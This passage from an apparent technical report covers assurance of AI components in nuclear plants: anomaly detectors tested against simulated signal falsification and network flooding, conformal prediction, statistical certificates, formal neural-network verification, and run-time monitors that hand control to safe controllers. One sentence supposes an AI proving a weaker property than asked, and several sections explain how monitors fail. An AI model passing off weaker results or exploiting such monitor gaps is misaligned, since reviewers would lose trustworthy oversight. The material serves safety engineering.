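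For the abnormal cases, the researchers imitated a trip button that has no effect when operators press it. They took normal recordings and switched the button's signal on every 20 seconds for 26 minutes, leaving the other signals unchanged. To imitate an attacker hiding the problem, they pasted normal data over one, two or three signals from the operators' console. They also flooded the network connection, raising its traffic from 30 packets a second to 870 and then 24,000. They assumed an attacker could not alter the sensors themselves or the AI.

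The software was a chain of three random forests, each a large group of decision trees that vote. Dahm and colleagues chose this method and its settings after trying more than 5,000 combinations. Each forest processed 20-second windows of data that started one second apart. The researchers tested the forests first on held-out data of the same kinds as the training data, then on a new attack that combined network flooding with false data in two other channels.

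| Question | Held-out data | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reactor's state abnormal? | Missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal windows, no false alarms in 37,560 normal ones | Missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal windows, no false alarms |
| Is someone flooding the network? | No errors | No errors |
| Are signals falsified, or is it another fault? | No errors in 1,240 windows | Answered "falsified" for all 7,522 windows and was wrong on 5,981 |

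The third forest was perfect on familiar attacks but gave the same answer to everything in the new test, a failure its earlier score did not predict. The first forest missed 23% of the abnormal windows in the new attack, a poor result for an alarm, though Dahm and colleagues describe its performance as robust.

The held-out scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 seconds, so they are far from independent. If the researchers divided the windows at random, many test windows were near copies of training windows. The 37,560 normal windows amount to about ten and a half hours of data. Even if an alarm stayed silent for all that time, its false alarm rate in service could be as high as one every three and a half hours, at 95% confidence. When the team tested all three forests together, only three windows contained falsified signals without network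 flooding. The forests classified all three correctly, but at the same confidence level, three successes cannot rule out a failure rate of 63%.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A component that could tell when a case lay outside its experience could hand it to a person. The simplest check measures how far the readings x lie from the training data:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the list of average readings and the matrix Σ records how the readings vary together. This catches odd combinations as well as extreme values. In a boiling water reactor, for example, pressure determines the temperature at which water boils, so a normal pressure and a normal steam temperature can still be an impossible pair. Engineers can also train a network to compress and rebuild normal data, and treat a large rebuilding error as a warning. A third method trains several networks separately and looks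 for cases on which they disagree.

Each method produces a score, and engineers have to choose the score that triggers the alarm. If 1% of normal readings trigger it, a check that runs every second will raise 864 false alarms a day. To limit false alarms to one a month, engineers would have to choose a score that normal readings reach only once in 2.6 million checks, and they would need months of normal data to find it.

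The rate of missed cases is harder to estimate. Testers can leave out one type of event at a time and see whether the check detects it, but this doesn't give a miss rate for events that nobody thought of. Falsified signals may pass easily, because an attacker can replay normal recordings, which match the data the check treats as familiar.

Another check compares a network's explanation for its answer with what experts would expect. Anderson and colleagues describe a case in which this check was misleading. Experts expected a spectrogram classifier to focus on vertical stripes. The image network did so before anyone had trained it on spectrograms, when it was classifying the pictures as curtains.

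### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any model and needs no assumption about how the model's errors are distributed. For example, if a diagnosis network gives each possible fault a probability, engineers could use conformal prediction to produce a set that contains the true fault at least 95% of the time.

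1. They set aside n cases that the network has not trained on, with known faults.
2. For each case, they calculate a score s = 1 − (the probability the network gave to the true fault). A high score means that the network did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 999 cases, that is the 950th smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new case, they list every fault whose probability is at least 1 − q.

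If the new case comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950 of 1,000, in which case the true fault is on the list. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but a bad network produces longer lists. An operator who reads "coolant leak or stuck valve" knows that the network cannot distinguish between the two, which is more useful than a single wrong answer.

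The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 95% of cases are common faults and 5% are rare ones, the lists could contain the true fault in 99% of the common cases and only 19% of the rare ones, and still reach 95% overall. Engineers can calibrate each fault separately if they have enough cases of each. A guarantee of 99.9% requires at least 999 cases, and with fewer the method has to list every fault.

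The guarantee fails when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. This can happen because of drift, a new type of event, or calibration on a simulator that differs from the plant. Readings taken seconds apart also violate the assumption that cases are interchangeable. If the true fault is not one of the network's output labels, no list of predicted faults can contain it. Engineers therefore cannot rely on the guarantee in rare accidents, when they most need protection.

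Some other methods also produce sets of answers, but without such a guarantee, so their developers have to measure how often the sets are right. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did this with NukeLM, a language model that sorts nuclear research abstracts into 60 disciplines. Anderson and colleagues report three methods with almost the same accuracy, 67–69%, whose sets contained the right discipline in 70.4%, 79.5% and 83.3% of cases. The best method took 217 minutes to calculate its results, and the second best took a minute and a half. For all three, the model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average (a calibration error of about 0.13). Sorting abstracts is much easier to score than answering an engineer's question, because each abstract has a known label.

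### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose using tests to certify a system. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of disturbances ε that the system has to withstand. The developer then estimates the failure rate within that range, and the system passes if the upper bound on the estimate is no higher than δ. The authority can also divide δ among several conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. For a leak detector, these could be noise, drift and stuck sensors. Having the authority set the threshold first is sensible because it stops developers from choosing it after seeing the result.

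The estimate comes from two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, makes many slightly disturbed copies of it and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if necessary, transforms them to fit better. From the fitted curve, it calculates the chance that the confidence in a wrong answer crosses the threshold for failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs from one category, such as "pedestrian detected", and averages the results. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

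A fitted curve lets a developer estimate small failure probabilities from relatively few samples. If failure lies six standard deviations from the average, a normal curve fitted to 1,000 samples puts its probability at about one in a billion. But 1,000 samples show only whether the middle of the distribution is normal. A distribution with slightly heavier tails could pass the same check and have a failure probability hundreds of times higher.

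RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% on networks of about 300 neurons. That is good agreement for failure rates of several per cent, but it does not show whether RoMA is accurate for rates near one in a billion.

To cover the uncertainty in the average, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. It gives the sample size needed to keep the error below t, except with probability α:

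n = ln(1/α) / (2t²).

Levy and Perl give the example of a failure probability δ of one in a billion, with 99% confidence. If the error in the estimate may be no larger than δ itself, the formula requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73 years at a billion samples a second. Levy and Perl concede that this bound is very conservative. If no test failed, 4.6 billion tests would be enough to show with the same confidence that the failure probability is below δ.

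Their case study, an emergency braking system for cars, describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rates. It sets δ per hour of operation, whereas gRoMA estimates a rate per input. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so the failure rate allowed per decision would be only 1/36,000 of the hourly limit.

gRoMA also starts only from inputs that the network already classifies correctly. It measures how easily a disturbance spoils a right answer and ignores the answers that were wrong to begin with. A leak detector that missed one leak in ten could get an excellent certificate, so an assessor would need its ordinary error rate as well.

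Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside ε, and say that drift can invalidate a certificate. Language models are also harder to certify, because their confidence values often fail the check for a normal distribution when researchers introduce typing errors. In one experiment, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but under the method's rules a model that fails the check cannot receive a certificate.

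## What can be proved about a neural network?

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set. Unlike a statistical certificate, it leaves no failure rate to estimate within that set. Software can now find such proofs for many small and medium-sized networks, often within minutes, but not yet for a whole language model. A proof is also of little use if the property was badly chosen.

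### How to state a property

For a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the basic property is

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

For a leak detector, X could be all readings with the pressure between 60 and 70 bar and the water level falling by more than 5 centimetres a minute. Y could be all leak probabilities above 0.9.

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Suppose a network estimates fuel temperature T from the measured power p and a list r of other readings. The estimate should never fall when the power rises and all else is equal:

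T(p′, r) ≥ T(p, r) whenever p′ ≥ p.

Engineers could also limit how much the estimate may change when the power changes by 1% of its range. The fuel temperature formula that Panczyk and colleagues published would fail that requirement, because the estimated temperature jumps by about a third of its range at one heat rate.

A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) writes the search as

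∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)).

A verifier checks whether any input x that meets a condition P makes the network N produce an output that meets a condition Q, where Q describes the bad outcome. If it finds such an input, engineers can confirm the result by running the network once. If it proves that none exists, the network cannot produce the bad outcome for any input that meets P. The verifier may also run out of time, because the problem is NP-complete and every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

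### Two small proofs

Take a network with two inputs, x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Its inner neurons use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 − h2.

The property to prove is that y is always above 0.1.

The quickest method calculates a range for each step. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and h1 and h2 keep these ranges. The output y is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.0 and at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These interval bounds cannot rule out a value of y below 0.1.

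They are too loose because they treat h1 and h2 as unrelated. For h1 to be 0.5, x1 has to be 0.4, and for h2 to be 0.5, x1 has to be 0.6. No single input does both. A better method keeps the formulas and lets the shared terms cancel:

y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2.

Since x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, y lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which proves the property. If x2 were the measured power and y the estimated temperature, the same formula would also prove that the estimate never falls when the power rises.

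Now let x2 range from 0.3 to 0.5 instead, and ask whether y is always above 0.58. The difference x1 − x2 can now be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, so ReLU sometimes changes it and sometimes doesn't. A verifier can replace ReLU with a straight line that is never below it on that range, h2 ≤ 0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.075. This gives

y ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.075 ≥ 0.55,

which just misses. So the verifier splits the problem in two. Where x1 is at least x2, y is 2·x2, which is at least 0.6. Where x1 is less than x2, h2 is zero and y is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.7. Both cases are above 0.58, and the proof is complete.

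If n neurons could each be active or inactive, there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, recomputing the bounds after every split and dropping each case as soon as its bounds prove the property. α,β-CROWN, the strongest current tool, also adjusts the slopes of its straight lines to tighten the bounds, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

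### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. The latest, in July 2026, involved 13 tools and 553 networks, which ranged in size from about 100 weights to 138 million, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These were some of the problems:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Property |
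|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a region of encounters |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A controlled system stays within its safe states |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 in all, with 2–16 disturbed in the robustness problems | Small disturbances have limited effect; predictions follow a stated trend or range |
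| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences keep their label |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | From 1 pixel to 150,528 values | The label survives changes to the chosen pixels |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Entrants chose the problems and set the time limits, which were at most a few minutes for most problems, so an engineer should not expect a 94% success rate on a new network.

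The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. A proof about changes to one pixel in a network with 138 million weights can be easier than a proof about changes to every pixel in a much smaller one. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. Some proofs about them originally took days, and the competition now allows about two minutes for each. Proofs about a leak detector that reads six plant instruments would probably be feasible too, if its network were about as small.

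Training an image classifier to be easy to verify can make it less accurate. One entrant trained such classifiers on small pictures in ten categories. In the setting where every pixel could shift by up to 8/255 (about 3%), the standard-width network classified 57% of undisturbed pictures correctly, and the verifier proved that its answer was both right and stable for 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of such pictures correctly, but hardly any of their answers stay correct under a deliberate disturbance of that size.

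Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists. The organisers therefore want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Some tools don't attempt a full proof. SobolBox, for example, may declare a property true after searching for violations and finding none, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

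Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. An output that was proved barely safe could therefore be unsafe in the plant. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than the rounding error.

### Networks that control something

The proofs so far each concern a single output from a network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls this open-loop verification. When a network controls a plant, each output changes the plant's state, which supplies the network's next input. Engineers need to prove that the plant stays safe as this closed loop runs.

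Suppose x is the difference between a temperature and its target, in degrees. Every minute a network applies a correction u = −0.5x, so the next difference is x + u = 0.5x. If x starts within ±1, it is within ±0.001 after ten minutes. A verifier that tracks only ranges would put u within ±0.5 and the next x within ±1.5, because it ignores the dependence of u on x. Its range for x would grow by half every minute and reach ±58 after ten. *POLAR-Express* (2023) therefore tracks such dependencies through the whole loop and across time steps.

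Engineers can avoid the long chain of steps by finding a quantity V that falls at every step, called a Lyapunov function. In this example V = x² works, because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. Proving that V falls in a single step from every state in a region then shows that the system settles down. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) teach control engineers to do this with a general verifier. They say that many earlier methods worked only for particular kinds of system or scaled poorly to larger ones. The competition's problem of this type has six inputs and a network of only 275 weights.

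Work on nuclear and related systems is at an earlier stage. In a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, Jiang analysed a neural controller in closed loop on a "rod reactor" benchmark, alongside a thermostat. In *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code*, Lopez Miguel and colleagues (2023) examined how to verify a neural network on programmable logic controllers, using a controller for the cooling towers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Programmable logic controllers are industrial computers that also run much of the equipment in power plants.

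In fusion research, *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) tried the Marabou verifier on networks that calculate the balance between plasma pressure and magnetic field. It treats verification as a requirement for using networks to control a fusion plant. PyRAT, a tool from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), placed third in the 2026 competition, solving 2,679 problems without a wrong answer.

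UNM-ISNPS (2026), a research institute at the University of New Mexico, trained networks to control a digital twin of a small sodium-cooled reactor and tested them on the twin. Those tests cover only the situations the institute ran. A simplified version of the twin could serve as the plant model in a closed-loop proof, though engineers would first have to show how much it differs from the reactor.

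### Proofs about language models

Researchers have proved facts about individual layers and components of language models, but nothing as useful as a guarantee that an assistant never gives a wrong vibration limit.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the stand-in networks that researchers use to read a model's features. The tests covered five families of language model, including Gemma 3 at the size Lee used for his reactor model. To look for failures, they listed the 20 most active features for a sentence, replaced one word with a synonym and listed them again. In the worst layer of Gemma 3, roughly 13 of the transcoder's 20 features stayed on the list. After a complete paraphrase, about seven did.

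Some of this instability belongs to the language model itself. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-word replacements.

Ladner and Althoff then used verification to bound the largest possible difference between a layer and its stand-in anywhere in a region around a sentence's internal representation. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones. Retraining one stand-in with the bound in its training target cut the proven gap by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features.

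Each of these proofs covers one layer. To combine them into a proof about a whole model, researchers would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies within the region they verified for the next. For one GPT-2 layer, the verified region was about five times too small.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tests whether a published explanation of a model still holds when the model's input changes slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 (components that choose which earlier words to use) as detectors of repeated names. Across 60 sentences, the method certified that one head kept its attention on the same word in every case, but the other did so in only 1.7%. Inspecting one sentence at a time would not have revealed the difference. However, the allowed changes were far smaller than the distance to the nearest other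 word, so the certified region around each sentence contains no other sentence. The results for several layers also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof.

The competition's sentence classifier suggests a more modest use, which is to screen the questions that reach a plant's assistant. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 4,000 weights classifies the list. The developers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew a box around the resulting lists and asked verifiers to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label. Such a proof would not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that the developers did not anticipate might fall outside the box.

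### From mechanism to proof

General verifiers don't use information about how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this information to shorten proofs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

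By examining the weights, the researchers found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number. It then copies whatever it attends to. They used this explanation to develop 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table shows results for four of them, averaged over the models.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
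|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method uses the fact that if such a model is right on every related sequence with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the full sequence. The third uses the explanation more heavily. Attention grows with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, so the proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst about them. This needs a sixteenth of the arithmetic, but the guarantee drops by 25 percentage points, even though the models are as accurate as before. The averaging step corrects the same kind of error that interval bounds made with x1, which was to let one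 quantity take two values at once.

Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter guarantee for the same amount of arithmetic. Researchers can therefore test their explanation of how a network works by trying to turn it into a guarantee, since a poor guarantee shows what the explanation left out.

This approach does not scale to larger models because explanations leave a small part of each component uncovered. A proof has to assume that these unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. In a network with dozens of layers, such errors could multiply at every layer.

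Later work has extended the method, but still on small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn operations on mathematical groups, where successive teams had found earlier explanations incomplete. Its explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter guarantees than the earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzed feed-forward layers, which Gross and colleagues had left out, and showed that one such layer approximately computes an integral. By June 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) had tried to derive proofs from crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders. It had no formal proof for its larger model and named the difficulty of writing such proofs by hand as the main bottleneck.

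### What AI changes about the cost

AI is greatly reducing the effort that kind of work takes. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took two months to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write out the proofs behind their method in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

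Checking proofs automatically matters more as AI writes more of them. A reviewer doesn't have to trust the AI that found a proof, or follow its reasoning, if a small and well-tested program confirms that the proof is valid. A regulator could run that program itself. The reviewer still has to read the statement that the AI proved, because a valid proof of a slightly weaker statement passes the same check. For example, an AI system that struggles to prove a property for all pressures up to 170 bar may instead prove it only for pressures up to 150 bar.

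If proofs took less work, engineers could verify a network again after every retraining, which would rarely be practical by hand. The AI could also suggest properties to prove, but someone who knows the plant would still have to decide whether they are the right ones.

### Choosing the right property

A network that always outputs 300 °C satisfies the temperature property, since its estimate never falls when the power rises. It is also perfectly stable under sensor noise. To rule out such a network, engineers would have to add a property that relates the estimate to the true temperature, which requires measurements or a trusted physics code.

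A property that looks sensible can also be false of the reactor. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. Operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. An engineer who shared their belief might have required that a network's estimate of the water in the reactor never fall when the pressuriser level rises. A network proved to have that property would have been guaranteed to make the operators' mistake.

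A proof about a controller also assumes that the plant model is accurate. In the temperature example, suppose that disturbances the model leaves out can add up to 0.2 degrees a minute. The difference then settles within ±0.4 degrees, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the true disturbances reach 0.6 degrees a minute, the limit is ±1.2 degrees, and the original limit doesn't hold for the plant even though every step of the proof is correct. In the competition's 275-weight problem, the controlled machine is a small drone, and the model of it is a neural network trained to imitate its motion. A proof that the drone is stable therefore depends on how well that network imitates it.

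Formal properties are easiest to state for tasks that a simple rule could handle without a neural network. "Trip whenever the pressure exceeds 168 bar" is a precise formal property, but a conventional trip program can carry it out and is easier to verify. Plant operators want networks for tasks such as finding cracks in ultrasonic data, where nobody can write a formula that separates cracks from harmless echoes. For such a task, engineers can prove that a small disturbance of a particular recording doesn't change the network's answer, but the proof can hold even if the network has missed a crack in that recording.

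## Can the surrounding design make up for an AI component that cannot be relied on alone?

Engineers design nuclear plants to stay safe even when pumps seize and gauges drift. They could treat an AI component without a defensible failure probability the same way, if something more dependable limits the harm it can do. This works fairly well for AI that controls equipment, because a conventional system can keep the equipment within safe limits, but much less well for AI that gives advice, because nobody can specify a safe range for advice.

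### Limits, isolation, monitoring and modules

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC want plants to use technology as simple as the task allows, and to pair AI with simple equipment that stops its unknown failures from causing harm. Many tasks may not need AI. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a survey by an Idaho National Laboratory project on automatic reactor control. The survey drew 47 responses, from reactor developers, equipment suppliers and universities among others, and only 21% of respondents considered AI necessary for autonomy.

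Where a plant uses AI, conventional systems can limit its inputs and outputs. Suppose an AI controller can move only one small control rod. A reactor's power rises faster as its surplus of neutrons approaches the small share that are released with a delay after fission. If withdrawing the rod completely adds a surplus of a tenth of that share, power takes about 70 seconds to double, even without the slowing effect of hotter fuel. If it adds half that share, power doubles in about four seconds. A designer can therefore choose a rod small enough that other equipment has time to respond to the AI's worst command.

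The limit has to cover the total effect of many commands. A controller allowed to raise power by 1% a minute could add 60% in an hour without ever taking a large step.

A mathematical proof about a neural network covers a stated set of inputs. A simple program could enforce that limit by checking each reading and taking the network out of service when the readings leave the set.

The regulators also recommend isolating the AI from other systems, monitoring both the AI and the plant, and dividing a large AI system into modules. Separate modules for diagnosis and control would let engineers test each one and trace a fault to its source. However, a module can fail in a new setting, as in the regulators' weld example. A camera system that spots fires in an auxiliary building might not work in a room full of safety equipment.

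### Run-time assurance

A plant can also let AI control equipment until the plant nears a limit. In the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed to try out new controllers safely, a complex controller without any safety guarantee does the normal work. A monitor watches the plant and switches to a simple safe controller when necessary, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. The safe controller may simply stop the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a monitor can decide when to switch by calculating every state the plant could soon reach.

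The monitor has to switch early enough. Suppose the coolant must stay below 330 °C and can heat up by at most 0.2 °C a second. The switch takes 5 seconds, the temperature rises another 2 °C before the safe controller turns it round, and the gauge may read 1 °C low. The monitor then has to act at

330 − (0.2 × 5) − 2 − 1 = 326 °C.

Engineers can check each of these numbers without knowing anything about the AI, apart from the fastest heating it could cause.

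In a related arrangement, the AI makes suggestions to a conventional controller, which makes the decisions. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, tested this on a simulated pressurised water reactor that had to follow changes in electricity demand. A conventional program solved an optimisation problem at each step to find the best boron adjustments, while keeping the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within a strict limit. The researchers trained networks to imitate this program, then ran each network through 1,000 simulated periods of 48 hours, first alone and then as a source of first guesses for the conventional program.

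| Learned controller | Average gap to the conventional program's adjustments | Runs within limits, alone | Runs within limits, as first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared encoding of all variables, small | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| One shared encoding, large | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Separate encodings for slow, fast and external variables | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Separate encodings, trained to avoid overlap | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |

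The network that imitated the program most closely broke the limit more than twice as often as the next-closest one. Average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a controller stays within limits. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in engineering that includes reactor control, proposes reporting average error and limit violations separately for this reason. Its gate, which would let only commands that pass a physics check reach the equipment, is still a research goal.

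The conventional program made the networks much safer, but it also took away most of their speed. A network alone finished a run in about 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent simulating the plant. The conventional program alone took 348 seconds, and the two together took about 290. Where a test of 1,000 runs had no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A year contains about 180 periods the length of a run, so that rate would mean a violation roughly every two years. The tests also used a single simulated plant whose equipment never changed.

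AI has now adjusted a real reactor under similar protection. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) adds a detail missing from the September account of the Purdue test. The team first adjusted the low-power reactor with an ordinary control loop, then with a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error in simulation. The model moved only an auxiliary rod, and the reactor's own safety systems could override it. The release gives no figures for how steadily the model held power and does not report whether the safety systems had to intervene.

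Harder tests proposed for the same reactor should be more informative. In the tests Agarwal lists, researchers would feed one sensor false data, block the remote connection, do both at once, or cause an unexpected change in the chain reaction. In the last test, the controller would have to detect the change and return the reactor to normal.

### Trust in the guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the most developed argument for this approach in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and argue that developers put too much effort into safe AI. Because engineers don't know exactly how learned components work, Bloomfield and Rushby would treat these components as untrusted black boxes and have something else check them while they run.

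Nuclear plants provide a precedent, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) also discusses. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects the plant when it strays from normal operation, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if that correction fails. The shutdown system has the simplest task, so engineers can examine it most thoroughly.

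A guard needs accurate information about the system it protects and its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that a self-driving car gets its picture of the road from machine learning, whose accuracy nobody can assure. A guard that relies on the same picture has the same weakness. Reactor control is easier, because instruments measure pressure, temperature and neutron level directly and known physics connects them, so engineers can write the guard's model as equations. Weld inspection is closer to the self-driving car, because no instrument directly shows whether a weld is cracked.

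A safeguard around an AI component can fail if the safeguard's own model is inaccurate. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a reinforcement-learning program chose power levels for a simulated salt-cooled reactor. A separate algorithm, called a reference governor, predicted the effect of each request and reduced any that would break one of three limits. One limit was 890 K (617 °C) at a heat exchanger's outlet. In the paper's example, the governor correctly predicted that a request would exceed this limit and changed the request, but the temperature still went over because the governor's fast surrogate model slightly underestimated it while power was changing. If engineers knew that the surrogate could be wrong by up to 5 K, they could have the governor enforce 885 K instead. They would need to measure that error during fast power changes, where it is largest.

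A planned controller for Purdue's reactor has a similar dependence. According to slides by Chatzidakis (2026), rules limit which control actions the software may consider, a learned model forecasts the effect of each one, and the software excludes any action forecast to exceed safety constraints. The rules hold however badly the AI behaves, but the exclusion step works only if the forecast is right, so it shouldn't count as an independent safeguard.

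### How much depends on independence

Suppose an AI controller makes mistakes that call on the protection system 0.5 times a year, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, the plant can expect

0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005

unprotected events a year, or one in 20,000 years. Now suppose that 1% of the AI's failures also mislead the protection system, because both rely on the same sensor. With d for demands a year, p for the protection system's failure probability and c for the share of AI failures that disable both, the rate is

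d × [c + (1 − c) × p] = 0.5 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001] ≈ 0.005.

That is one unprotected event in about 200 years, a hundred times worse. Improving the protection system so that it failed only once in 100,000 demands would still leave the rate at about 0.005 per year, because nearly all the risk now comes from the shared sensor.

The pressure example from the nuclear rules shows how this could happen. The vessel is safe if the reactor trips before 170 bar, and the trip setting is 168. If all four gauges read 10 bar low, the controller raises the real pressure to correct a shortfall that doesn't exist, and the protection system doesn't trip until the real pressure reaches 178 bar. Two-out-of-four voting protects against one bad gauge, but not against a technician who calibrates them all with the same faulty reference.

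Separate sensors remove that link, but two programs written by different teams may still struggle with the same situations. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 cases, and all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of cases, where each program fails one time in ten. Both then fail together once in 10,000 cases, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give once in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can validate the assumption that such failures are independent. That is another reason to pair a neural network with a conventional system.

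Operating experience can't settle the matter either. To show with 95% confidence that the AI misleads the protection system in less than 1% of its failures, a plant would need to record 299 failures without such a case. At one failure every two years, that would take about 600 years. A simulator could produce failures much faster, but it would include only the shared causes that somebody had built into it. An assessor therefore has to trace what the two systems have in common, including sensors, power supplies, network connections, software tools and maintenance staff. An AI tool that schedules the calibration of protection gauges belongs on that list even if it never interacts with the controller.

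### What a cautious monitor costs

A monitor that acts early is safer but interrupts normal operation more often. In the coolant example, suppose the temperature normally varies randomly around 325 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A monitor set to 326 °C that takes one reading a minute would react to harmless variations about 33 times a day. Running the plant 1 °C cooler would cut that to about once in three weeks but make the plant somewhat less efficient.

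If the safe controller can keep the reactor at power, a needless switch to it is only a nuisance. If it can only shut the reactor down, the plant stops generating electricity and has to rely on its cooling equipment to remove decay heat. Staff may then be tempted to raise the monitor's threshold, which uses up the margin that made the design safe.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing runtime assurance designs are known to be overly conservative and can, in principle, still allow safety violations. They used reinforcement learning to find better rules for switching between controllers and tested them on aircraft models. Their method let the experimental controller run longer than existing approaches did while still guaranteeing safety, though only for the modelled aircraft.

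### Advice and engineering analysis

A limit on rod movement works because engineers can define safe movements in advance. But advice such as "start the second pump" may be right in one situation and harmful in another. To reject it every time it was wrong, a program would need its own way to determine the right action.

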